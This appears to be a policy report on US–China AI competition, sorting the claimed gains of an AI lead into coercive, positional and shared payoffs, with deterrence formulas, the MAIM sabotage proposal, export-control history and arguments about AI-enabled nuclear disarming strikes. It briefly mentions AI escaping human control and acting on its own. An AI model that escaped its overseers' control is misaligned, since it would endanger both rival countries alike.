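# Which gains from an AI lead can a rival's defences deny? Coercive and positional payoffs

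## The question and the ideas it rests on

The United States and China are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many writers on security ask what either would gain by pulling far ahead. The state ahead (the leader) could gain in two ways. It could turn its AI against the state behind (the rival), for example by breaking into the rival's power grid or frightening its government into concessions. It could also use the same AI at home, in factories and laboratories, to become richer, more knowledgeable and more admired than the rival without acting against it.

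Suppose a rival has networks nobody can break into and nuclear forces nobody can destroy in a first strike. The two economies start out the same size, but AI lets the leader's grow by 10 per cent a year while the rival's grows by 3 per cent. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. After ten years the leader's economy is nearly twice as large as the rival's. The rival's defences worked throughout but had no effect on that result.

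In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI will neither make a disarming first strike reliable nor produce a perfect defence against nuclear attack. A state with a massive economic and conventional military advantage therefore still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed rival can fall far behind and still be unconquerable.

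A coercive payoff is a gain that the leader gets only by threatening or harming the rival. A positional payoff is a gain in relative wealth, knowledge or status that comes to the leader whatever the rival's defences. A shared payoff, such as a cure for a disease, is one the leader would value just as much if the rival had it too. Writers have claimed gains of every sort for an AI lead, from disarming strikes to runaway growth. The question is which kind dominates in the leads that could plausibly arise. By making itself hard to harm, a rival can remove much of the reason to race for AI if most of the gain is coercive, but little of it if most of the gain is positional.

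### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

The idea that a defence can remove someone's reason to act comes from Cold War deterrence theory. To deter someone is to persuade them not to act because the likely costs outweigh the benefits. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of doing this in a January 1959 monograph. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment discourages it by threatening costs in return. In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) developed this distinction and tried to bring deterrence and defence into one theory.

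In *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, a book review, Patrick Swan illustrates denial with a parked car. An owner who fits an anti-theft device, or leaves nothing valuable inside, makes it likelier that a thief will choose an easier target. The device lowers the thief's chance of success, while leaving nothing valuable inside lowers what success is worth. Swan also lists cameras, which seem to belong at least partly with punishment, since a recording helps the police find the thief afterwards.

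The military example is NATO. Troops and tanks that could stop a Soviet army from taking territory would have deterred by denial, and American nuclear weapons aimed at the Soviet Union deterred by punishment. NATO's ground forces were much weaker than the Soviet ones, so the alliance relied mainly on punishment. Once Soviet weapons could reach the American mainland, Europeans began to doubt that Washington would carry out its nuclear threat. Colonel Aihito Yamashita tells this history in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* and notes that Snyder saw no absolutely sharp line between denial and punishment. American soldiers stationed on the border, for instance, would fight an invader, but they were also a tripwire that made the nuclear threat more believable.

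Yamashita borrows a formula from Alexander George, another American theorist of deterrence, for the conditions under which deterrence is likely to work:

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C is the cost to the aggressor, R is the further damage the aggressor expects to risk, and B is the benefit of a successful attack. Deterrence is likely to hold when the aggressor believes the left side is larger. Following Snyder's monograph, Yamashita describes punishment as heavy damage with a generally low p, because a defender hesitates to use hugely destructive weapons against an enemy who can reply in kind. Denial combines lighter damage with a high p, and an aggressor can estimate the damage more easily.

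The formula is rough, and Yamashita offers it only as a model. It assumes that the aggressor loses the benefit whenever the defender responds. This assumption fits a blocked invasion better than a punished one, since an army can take a province first and be punished later. Still, the formula shows that a defender can influence not only the probability and the cost but also the benefit, B, as with the car that has nothing in it.

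In defensive denial, a state makes itself hard to harm or frighten, which reduces what a rival can gain from an AI lead. Snyder distinguished deterrence, which works on the enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. Defensive denial is meant to do both. A hardened grid, for example, blunts an attack if one comes, and the prospect of that makes the lead less attractive in the first place.

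### Brute force and the power to hurt

"Threatening or harming" covers two different activities, which the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966). Brute force means taking what you want, by seizing, expelling or disarming, and it depends only on having more strength than the opponent. Coercion means making someone give you what you want. It relies on what Schelling called the power to hurt, which is the ability to cause pain that the victim will make concessions to avoid.

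Schelling's examples show that the same violence can be either brute force or coercion. Soldiers used brute force when they hunted down Comanches to exterminate them, and coercion when they raided Comanche villages to make the survivors behave. He also pointed out that societies mostly deal with criminals through the power to hurt, by threatening jail rather than surrounding every house with walls and armed guards. In Snyder's terms, the threat of jail is deterrence by punishment, and the walls and guards would be deterrence by denial.

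Unlike brute force, coercion works only if the victim understands what the coercer wants and believes that giving in will bring relief. A threat also works best when it isn't carried out, while brute force has to be used. And brute force cannot get anything that needs the victim's collaboration. Schelling's example of coercion is a policeman walking a man to jail in a hold that hurts but eases as long as the man uses his own legs.

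One army's strength can offset another's, but the pain one side suffers does nothing to reduce the other's. In Schelling's account, an adversary's ability to hurt a state back affects whether that state is willing to carry out a threat and whether anyone believes it. So a rival's hardened infrastructure and its retaliatory forces protect it in different ways. Hardening reduces the damage that an AI-assisted cyberattack could do. Submarines that survive a first strike leave the rival's power grid as fragile as before, but they make the AI leader more reluctant to attack it.

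A leader could use AI to locate all of a rival's missile launchers and then destroy them, which would be brute force. It could also keep in reserve, during a negotiation, an AI able to black out the rival's cities, which would be coercion. Schelling used the word "coercion" only for the second, but this report counts both gains as coercive payoffs because both depend on the rival's vulnerability and shrink when that vulnerability is removed.

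### Positional goods

The other kind of gain is called positional, a term from the economist Fred Hirsch. His *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) asked why people in rich countries were not more satisfied by getting richer. Part of his answer was that economic growth can multiply some goods but not others. Factories can make enough refrigerators for every household, and each one still keeps food as cold as before. But a degree that helps its holder get one of a few good jobs helps less as more people earn degrees, and a quiet house in the country stops being quiet once everyone moves there. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. He called goods like the degree and the house positional because their value to one person depends on what other people have.

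Some of the things states want are positional. Only one country can have the largest economy, or the universities that draw the best scientists. The rival matters to such a gain as a point of comparison. Coercion requires a rival that has something to lose and does as the coercer says, whereas outgrowing a rival requires nothing from it.

A relative gain is positional here only if the leader gets ahead by its own growth or discoveries. If the leader wrecked the rival's industry, it would also become relatively richer, but that gain depends on the rival's vulnerability and is coercive. A single invention can have both shared and positional payoffs. Patients recover from a disease equally well whichever country found the cure, so their recovery is a shared payoff, while the credit for finding it first goes to one country and is positional.

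### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

How large any of these gains could be depends on how capable the AI is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues left their contributors free to choose one, and found that most definitions describe a system that performs valuable tasks at or beyond human level, across a general scope and with some autonomy. Superintelligence is a stronger notion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define it as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.)

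Large positional gains might come without superintelligence, because a state with AGI in the ordinary sense could add to its workforce by buying computer chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as turning capital into labour. Some of the coercive gains that writers discuss, such as finding every hidden missile submarine, seem to need more capable AI, though nobody can say with much confidence which gains require superintelligence.

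In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how believers in this outcome expect it to come about. AI would first take over AI research, so that even a small lead would widen and competitors could not catch up. The leader would then apply its AI to weapons until it could neutralise everyone else's defences cheaply and at little risk.

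Amadori and colleagues define a decisive strategic advantage in terms of "unilateral military and economic dominance", but a state may be able to have one kind of dominance without the other. On Fearon's view, a state could gain economic dominance over a nuclear power and never gain military dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of military dominance. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact, and a "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the winner's will. Only the monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage is also a threshold that a leader either reaches or does not, whereas relative wealth varies by degree. A rival that keeps the leader below the threshold has prevented domination but may still face a very large positional gap.

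### MAIM and the answer from defence

In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a way to keep any state from reaching that threshold. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state watching a competitor race toward superintelligence has a reason to sabotage the project, because the competitor could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone or keep control and be able to dominate everyone. The watching state can start with espionage and covert tampering with a training run, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and as a last resort bomb them. Knowing this, each state should expect its own bid for dominance to fail and so hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is already the default situation between the AI superpowers, and they want governments to make it more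 stable through measures such as clear escalation ladders and data centres placed far from cities.

Some strategists worry about a peace that rests on threats to attack data centres, and they have looked to defence for an answer. If a rival can make itself hard to disarm or blackmail, the leader gains less from winning the AI race. The leader then has less reason to race, and the rival has less to lose and so less reason to attack the leader. RAND researchers developed defensive strategies along these lines in 2026.

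Hendrycks and colleagues give reasons to doubt that defensive denial can achieve much. They argue that AI often favours the attacker, citing operators of power and water systems, who may leave software unpatched for years, and America's Strategic Defense Initiative, which never produced a shield against nuclear missiles. They also regard some defences as dangerous. A shield good enough to stop a rival's missiles would leave the rival unable to retaliate, and they count it among the possible superweapons. So defensive denial has to mean things like secure networks and survivable forces, which protect their owner without disarming anyone else. It also addresses only one of the two fears behind MAIM. Being hard to blackmail does little directly to protect a state from a competitor's AI that has escaped control, although a slower race might make such an accident less likely.

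The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe the technology can do. Fear that a competitor will soon be able to launch a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is not technically feasible. By the same reasoning, a rival's defences remove the leader's motive to race only if the leader thinks they will hold, and the rival's motive to sabotage only if the rival thinks so too.

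Suppose everyone does believe in them. George's formula then shows what defence can and cannot do to a bid for AI dominance. Here p is the chance that the rival sabotages the project, C + R is what the leader loses if that happens, and B is the prize. The formula fits this case better than it fits a punished invasion, since a wrecked project yields no prize. MAIM raises p and the costs, while defensive denial lowers B.

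In an invented example, p is one half, C + R is 60 and B is 100. The leader's expected loss is 30 and its expected gain is 50, so it goes ahead. If the whole prize is coercive and the rival's defences halve it, the expected gain drops to 25 and the leader does better to hold back. But if only 30 of the 100 is coercive and the other 70 is positional, even perfect defences leave a prize of 70. The expected gain is then 35, still above the expected loss of 30, so the leader goes ahead with its bid even though it has no means of hurting the rival.

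## Sorting the claimed payoffs

The split of the leader's prize in the last example, 30 parts coercive and 70 positional, was an assumption. To find the split for a real AI lead, an analyst can ask one or two questions about each claimed gain.

### The two questions

A gain is coercive if the leader would no longer have it were nobody able to harm or frighten the rival. Any other gain is shared if the leader would value it just as much even if the rival had it too, and positional if not.

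Suppose a leader uses AI to plant malicious code in a rival's power grid and then demands that the rival pull its troops back from a disputed border. The demand would fail if nobody could break into the grid, so the withdrawal is a coercive payoff. If the leader also uses AI to develop a malaria vaccine, the rival's defences don't affect it. The vaccine's protection is a shared payoff, while the credit for being first is positional.

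"Harm" needs a narrow definition, because almost anything the leader achieves may disappoint the rival. The leader harms the rival when it attacks, robs or sabotages it, or cuts it off from things its economy already depends on. Winning customers with a better product doesn't count. Shooting down bombers the rival has sent doesn't count either, since otherwise every successful defence would be a coercive gain.

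Wealth is partly shared and partly positional. If AI doubled the leader's national income, its citizens could afford better housing and health care, and they would enjoy these as much in a world where the rival's income had doubled too. But in that world the leader would be no better able to outspend the rival than before. Suppose, as an illustration, that a government would pay 100 for a decade of AI growth if the rival stood still and 60 if the rival grew just as fast. Then 60 is shared and 40 is positional. No government publishes such numbers, and officials within one government would disagree about them, so in practice an analyst has to work with a range. (A government that cares mostly about trade might even give the higher figure for the case where the rival grows, because a richer rival buys more.)

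The leader gets the shared 60 even if the rival keeps pace, so that payoff is a good reason to build AI but not a reason to be ahead.

A shared gain can still be bad. A dictator who uses AI to watch every citizen gains a firmer hold on power, and he values that hold just as much if a neighbouring dictator has one too.

### The gains that writers have claimed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made some of the most dramatic claims in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological edge of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner thought a country with such a lead could probably even destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, by finding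 its submarines with better sensors and sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones. He thought a lead of only months might be enough to shut down the rival's military by hacking, or to threaten its officials and their families with death.

Those gains are all coercive. Aschenbrenner also imagined a leader that uses an engineered disease as a weapon and withholds the cure. A cure is the usual example of a shared payoff, but this one would be valuable to the leader as a weapon because the rival lacked it.

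Hendrycks and colleagues describe similar weapons, including a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. The sabotage that MAIM relies on is coercive too, like wrecking a rival's industry, and it would fail against a data centre that no saboteur could reach. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone can build one. They estimate that burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. An analyst who classes a payoff as coercive therefore knows that defence is the relevant remedy, but not whether it will work.

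In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research organisation RAND listed five problems that AGI could create for national security. Mitre presented the list to a US Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). One item, "wonder weapons", is clearly a prize for the leader. An example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate in kind. Another, a "systemic shift" in national power as militaries adopt AGI, could favour whoever adapts best. The other three are amateurs who learn to make dangerous weapons, AI systems that act on their own, and the instability of the race itself. These threaten the leader as well as the rival, so avoiding them is a shared payoff.

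Economic gains appear in nearly all of this writing. Aschenbrenner thought growth might reach tens of per cent a year, so that within a decade the leader's economy would dwarf everyone else's. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Mitre argued in 2025 that the United States and China are running at least five races at once. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, their summary of the argument, lists innovation, military and intelligence use, use across the economy, the supply of AI infrastructure and standards to the rest of the world, and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should want to avoid. They think the United States has a narrow lead in innovation and a much weaker position in the other races. China, for example, installs more industrial robots than any other country.

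*Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has the longest list of shared gains. He hoped for enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development, and for progress towards peace. But he also wanted a coalition of democracies, an "entente", to use AI for military superiority and offer its benefits to countries that joined. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reported that others privately call this strategy "hegemony" and argued that it works against American interests. His main objection was that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, the winner of the race may not get any of these payoffs.

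Both men made their claims in 2024, and neither has dropped the idea of using AI against adversaries or pulling ahead of them. That September, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab page outlining Aschenbrenner's essays still included the claim of "a decisive economic and military advantage", and by then he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Dubach's later review of his forecasts, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where governments loosened export controls instead of tightening security as he had expected. Amodei turned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, he supports using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" but wants democracies to avoid uses that would make them resemble autocracies. Disrupting an autocracy from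 the inside is coercive, since it works only if the AI leader's operations can reach the rival's people or institutions, which awkwardly makes censorship a kind of defence.

An analyst has to split some claimed gains before sorting them. Aschenbrenner expected the United States, once it was sure to win, to offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous weapons. The promise of non-interference matters only to a state that fears interference, so anything China concedes in return for it is a coercive payoff. Medicines or cheap energy would appeal even to a China that nobody could coerce, and the limits it accepted in return for them would mostly be a shared payoff, since both countries are safer if fewer groups have such weapons.

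The missile shield that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about would also give the leader two payoffs. Safety from missiles is a shared payoff, because it keeps its value if the rival is safe too. Freedom to attack the rival without fear of retaliation is a coercive payoff, because it is worth nothing against a rival that nobody can harm.

The table sorts the main claims. The prestige claim comes from Kahl and Mitre's article *The Real AI Race*, which quotes Vice President JD Vance as wanting American AI to remain the "gold standard worldwide".

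| Claimed payoff | Who describes it | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming strike on nuclear forces | Aschenbrenner; Hendrycks and colleagues | Coercive | It fails if the leader cannot find or reach the rival's weapons |
| Crippling cyberattack | Mitre; Hendrycks and colleagues | Coercive | It needs networks that the leader can break into |
| Sabotage of the rival's AI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Coercive | The leader gets ahead by damaging the rival, not by its own progress |
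| Forced concessions | Aschenbrenner | Coercive | The rival's government gives in only if it is afraid |
| Weakening an autocracy from inside | Amodei, in The Decoder's report | Coercive | The leader's operations must reach the rival's people or institutions |
| Missile shield | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shared and coercive | Safety is shared; freedom to attack needs a vulnerable rival |
| Military and intelligence use of AI | Kahl and Mitre; Mitre | Mixed | The answer depends on what the forces are for |
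| Faster growth | Aschenbrenner; Hendrycks and colleagues; Kahl and Mitre | Shared and positional | Living standards are shared; economic rank is positional |
| Share of the world's AI market | Kahl and Mitre | Positional | Only one country can have the largest share, but it can win that share by selling |
| Control of technical standards | Kahl and Mitre | Shared and positional | Everyone gains from compatible equipment; one country's firms gain most from rules that suit them |
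| Scientific priority, such as reaching AGI first | Kahl and Mitre | Positional | Credit for being first goes to one country |
| Cures and new knowledge | Amodei | Shared | They work as well when the rival has them |
| Prestige | Officials quoted in *The Real AI Race* | Positional | It consists in looking better than others |
| A government's control over its own citizens | Aschenbrenner; Hendrycks and colleagues | Shared | Its value to the ruler does not depend on the rival |
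| Avoiding an AI catastrophe | Mitre; Kahl and Mitre | Shared | The catastrophe would hurt both countries |

### Threats to withhold and quiet withholding

Without using force, a state can hurt a rival that buys things from it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains that global networks for money, data and goods often run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can spy on what passes through it or cut off an adversary's access, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect when access is cut off. In 2012, for example, the European Union made SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks.

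A state that extracts concessions by threatening such a cut-off is using leverage by withholding. Its gain is coercive, because a rival with nothing to fear from the cut-off would concede nothing. But hardened networks and missile submarines do little to protect the rival from a cut-off. It needs substitutes, such as a second supplier, a stockpile or its own factory.

The trade conflict between the United States and China shows this. On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Motors, cars and fighter jets depend on these magnets, and China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. Car makers soon ran short, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week in May. The United States complained that China was slow to issue licences, and it restricted exports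 of chip-design software in return. Negotiators settled that dispute in London in June, and in July the United States said Nvidia could again sell China the H20, an AI chip whose export it had blocked in April.

On October 9 China went further and claimed the right to license foreign products containing even traces of its rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. When he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30, China agreed to suspend the October rules for a year. The United States agreed to halve one of its tariffs and to suspend, also for a year, a new rule extending its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. China's April licensing rules stayed in place.

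So China's leverage worked, at least in part, and it did not come from a lead in AI. An AI leader can be the vulnerable side. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that many countries rely on Chinese parts for drones and that the West relies on Taiwan for its most advanced AI chips.

Substitutes take years to build. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, to finance a new magnet factory that the company expected to open in 2028. After China interrupted Japan's rare-earth supplies in 2010, Japan financed an Australian producer and reduced its dependence on China from about 90 per cent to about 60. It still depended heavily on China in January 2026, when China banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces during a dispute over Taiwan.

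American controls on AI chips began differently. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain key technologies. The next month the administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, without offering to lift the restrictions in return for concessions. This was quiet withholding, and the lead it preserves is positional, because the leader benefits even if the rival is not frightened and gives up nothing. An article in Foreign Affairs puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70 per cent and the Chinese share at around ten, although nobody can say exactly how much of the gap is due to the controls.

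The distinction between coercive and positional payoffs blurs when a state cuts off something the rival already uses. The shock of factories suddenly going idle is harm, and a stockpile can soften it. The lasting lack of better chips is the lead itself, and to end it the rival has to learn to make such chips or find another seller.

Suppose a rival's banks and hospitals run on the leader's AI models, and the leader threatens to switch the models off. A domestic model two years out of date might keep the banks and hospitals running, and the threat would then lose its force. The leader would still have the better model and the extra growth and discoveries that come from it. So a mediocre substitute can defeat the leverage that comes from withholding AI, but the positional gain disappears only if the rival catches up.

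The same control can serve both purposes in turn. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, its commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to the agreement on magnets, so a restriction that had protected a lead became something to trade. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the US government got a quarter of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its licensing rules to allow this. In effect, the United States was selling part of its positional gain. Beijing, meanwhile, had discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 and pushed them towards Chinese chips.

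### Unclaimed resources and stolen secrets

An AI leader might be first to mine the Moon or the asteroids on a large scale. Whether that would be profitable is a question for the economic estimates. The gain is largely positional, because the best sites are limited and the leader gets more from them if the rival isn't there. It is not coercive, because the leader could take unowned resources even if nobody could harm or frighten the rival. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but lawyers disagree about what it means for material mined there. If the leader disabled the rival's spacecraft to keep them away, its continued hold on the sites would be coercive, and the rival could deny it with sturdier spacecraft.

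Stealing a secret harms the rival, even though the rival keeps its copy. The theft depends on a weakness in the rival's security, and with better security the leader would get nothing. The gain is therefore coercive, even if the secret is the recipe for a medicine. The sorting is meant to show which gains the rival's defences can deny, so how the leader gets the medicine matters more than what the medicine does.

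Most of the worry about theft, though, is that rivals will steal from the leader. Aschenbrenner thought China could easily steal the algorithms of American AI companies, or even a finished model, and Kahl and Mitre name theft of intellectual property as one reason the American lead is fragile. A rival that catches up by stealing shrinks the leader's positional gains, and the defence that matters in that case is the leader's own.

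### Common sorting errors

Some military gains, such as the safety that a missile shield provides, are not coercive, though people tend to class them all that way. Mitre expects AGI to change, among other things, how easily armies can hide and how easily they can find each other. An army that gets better at hiding is safer whatever the rival's defences are, but if it gets better at finding the rival's launchers, the rival can reverse that gain by hiding them better. An analyst who counted both gains as coercive would overestimate what the rival's defences can achieve.

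Growth is easy to count twice. Aschenbrenner expects the leader to have an enormous economy and also robot factories that turn out millions of interceptors and billions of drones, but those weapons are part of the economy's output. If AI adds a hypothetical 100 to the leader's output and the government spends 30 of that on weapons, the total gain is still 100, not 130. Whether the 30 then wins concessions from the rival is a separate question, about conversion. Similarly, most of the value of winning Kahl and Mitre's race to innovate comes through the races to use AI in the economy and the military. Once those are on the list, innovation adds only the credit for being first. Sabotaging a rival and gaining a lead as a result also count as one gain, which belongs with the coercive ones.

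The most common mistake may be to treat "dominance" as a single payoff. Soon after he returned to office, President Trump signed an order to sustain America's "global AI dominance", which could mean the best models, the largest market share, the strongest army or all of these. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND model of the race, finds that the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but that each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does. It then adds "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike as separate factors, and finds that each makes the competition worse. An analysis that treated dominance as a single prize could not separate growth from weapons in this way, or examine which of them a rival's defences affect.

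The gains also arrive at different times. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the lead on AI benchmarks changes hands every month and gives no lasting advantage, while competition to build the platforms that others use has no end point. Brian Jackson, in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), argues that even the first country to reach advanced AI would collect its benefits gradually and suffer losses from accidents along the way. A country that started later but handled accidents better could overtake it, so a state might dominate AI research for years and still gain less economically than a rival.

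## Estimating how much defence takes from coercive gains

A rival's defences can reduce a coercive payoff, but few work every time, so the analyst has to estimate how much of the payoff is left.

### The leader's calculation

Suppose the leader is deciding whether to coerce the rival, for example by threatening to black out its cities unless it gives up a disputed island. Let p be the chance that the attempt works, B the value of the prize, F the cost to the leader if the attempt fails, and C the cost of trying, which the leader pays either way. (In George's formula p was the chance that the defender retaliates. Here it is the chance that the leader succeeds.) The leader's expected gain is

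pB − (1 − p)F − C

If the leader does nothing, it gains nothing, so the attempt is worth making only if this sum is above zero. Setting the sum to zero and collecting the terms that contain p gives p(B + F) = F + C. The break-even chance of success is therefore

(F + C) / (B + F)

In an invented case, B is 100, F is 40 and C is 10. If p is 0.6, the attempt is worth 60 − 16 − 10 = 34. If the rival improves its defences and p falls to 0.3, the attempt is worth 30 − 28 − 10 = −8, and a sensible leader doesn't make it. The break-even chance is 50/140, or about 0.36. The improved defences would still fail three times in ten, but they remove the whole gain because the leader no longer tries.

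If B is instead 1,000, perhaps because the leader expects to dominate the rival for good, the break-even chance falls to 50/1,040, or about 0.05. Defences that cut p from 0.6 to 0.3 then reduce the value of the attempt from 574 to 262, which still gives the leader plenty of reason to go ahead. To deter the attempt, the rival would need defences that work more than 95 per cent of the time.

Finally, suppose the rival has nuclear weapons and would use them if the attempt failed, so that F is 5,000. The break-even chance rises to 5,010/6,000, or about 0.84.

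| Illustrative case | B | F | C | Break-even chance | Worth at p = 0.6 | Worth at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest prize | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.36 | 34 | −8 |
| Very large prize | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 0.05 | 574 | 262 |
| Very large prize, nuclear retaliation | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.84 | −1,410 | −3,210 |

Nuclear retaliation deters by punishment rather than denial, so it leaves p unchanged and makes failure much worse. Its effect depends on whether the leader believes the threat. If the leader thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that a failed attempt would bring nuclear retaliation, the expected loss from failure is 40 + 250 = 290, and the break-even chance drops to about 0.23. Few leaders would expect a nuclear reply to a failed attack on a customs computer, so missile submarines protect a state's survival much better than they protect its customs computers.

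### Putting numbers to the formula

Defences against particular weapons lower p. Patched networks make a threatened blackout less likely to succeed, vaccine stocks do the same for a threatened epidemic, and a public that distrusts unverified video is less likely to panic at a forged broadcast. The calculation depends on the chance of success over the whole campaign. A leader that can make five independent attempts on a power grid, each with a 0.3 chance of success, has a 0.83 chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the campaign below the modest prize's break-even chance of 0.36, the defenders would have to cut each attempt's chance to about 0.08.

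B is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, since nobody has ever won the larger prizes. An analyst can instead calculate how large B would have to be to justify the attempt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, does this for a nuclear first strike. In the notation used here, B must exceed (C + (1 − p)F)/p. With p at 0.3 and C at 10, that threshold is about 127 if F is 40 and 11,700 if F is 5,000. Officials may find it easier to say whether anything is worth that much to them than to name a value for B.

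The formula also gives doing nothing a value of zero. A leader that expects to lose its advantage soon might value waiting at −20, and then an attempt worth −8 looks better. The same defences would therefore deter a leader more reliably if it were confident of keeping its advantage.

### Could AI undo nuclear retaliation?

Setting F at 5,000 assumes that enough of the rival's weapons would survive for it to retaliate. If AI let the leader destroy them all at once, or stop them in flight, F would fall back towards 40 and the break-even chance towards 0.05. Both figures therefore depend heavily on whether Fearon is right that AI can't do either.

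In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon refuses to assume that AI can do anything physics allows, because that would mean endless threats, no defences and no sensible way to discuss policy. He asks instead what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its missile submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and any hidden stores of warheads at nearly the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned. Nobody could rehearse the operation against the real targets, so Fearon doesn't see how AI could reliably estimate its chance of success. A leader whose break-even chance is 0.05 can tolerate a large error in its estimate of p, but at 0.84 it needs good grounds for being nearly certain, which are hard to get without a test.

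Suppose the rival has ten submarines and a hundred mobile launchers, and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the leader has only about a one in three chance of destroying all 110. To raise that to 0.84, it would need a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each target. Real failures would not be independent, though, because one software fault could make every shot fail and one breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine.

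The leader might try to paralyse the rival's command system by hacking. Operators already keep much of the equipment that controls nuclear weapons off outside networks, a practice called air-gapping, and Fearon expects them to do so more strictly as the threat grows. For orders that must travel by radio, he suggests combining encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. Even a successful hack would be temporary, so the attacker would have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before it wore off.

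Randomness helps the defender too. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in a private room, no AI can know the result before the order goes out. Missiles that change course at random in flight would be similarly hard for a missile shield to stop.

Even if a shield stopped every missile, nuclear weapons could still arrive by other routes. Fearon mentions underwater drones released near ports and small bombs that agents smuggle into the enemy's country in advance. Smugglers bring in huge quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking its airfields. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences. Fearon also notes that if submarines ever became easy to detect at sea, the United States, Russia and China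 could keep their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who run a nuclear force. He doubts that nuclear weapons would be the main worry in such a world.

### Geist on finding the weapons

The plan to disarm a nuclear power starts with finding its weapons, and for this step Fearon relies on the RAND researcher Edward Geist. Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) examines sensor fusion, the combining of readings from many satellites, microphones and other instruments into one picture. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), sets out Geist's two reasons for doubting that better computers will solve sensor fusion.

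Sensor data can be wrong, because enemies plant false reports and instruments break. To decide which readings to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of which ones are unreliable, and cannot get that theory from more readings of the same doubtful kind.

The other comes from the theory of computation. Many different arrangements of forces could produce the same readings. Each extra reading rules some of them out, but it also has to be checked against everything else. In the worst case, this work grows faster than anyone can add computers, so the calculation could take centuries when the attacker has only minutes.

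Military officers have been too hopeful about this before. In October 1996 Ronald Fogelman, the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. That period is over, and Russia and China still protect missiles by moving them around on trucks.

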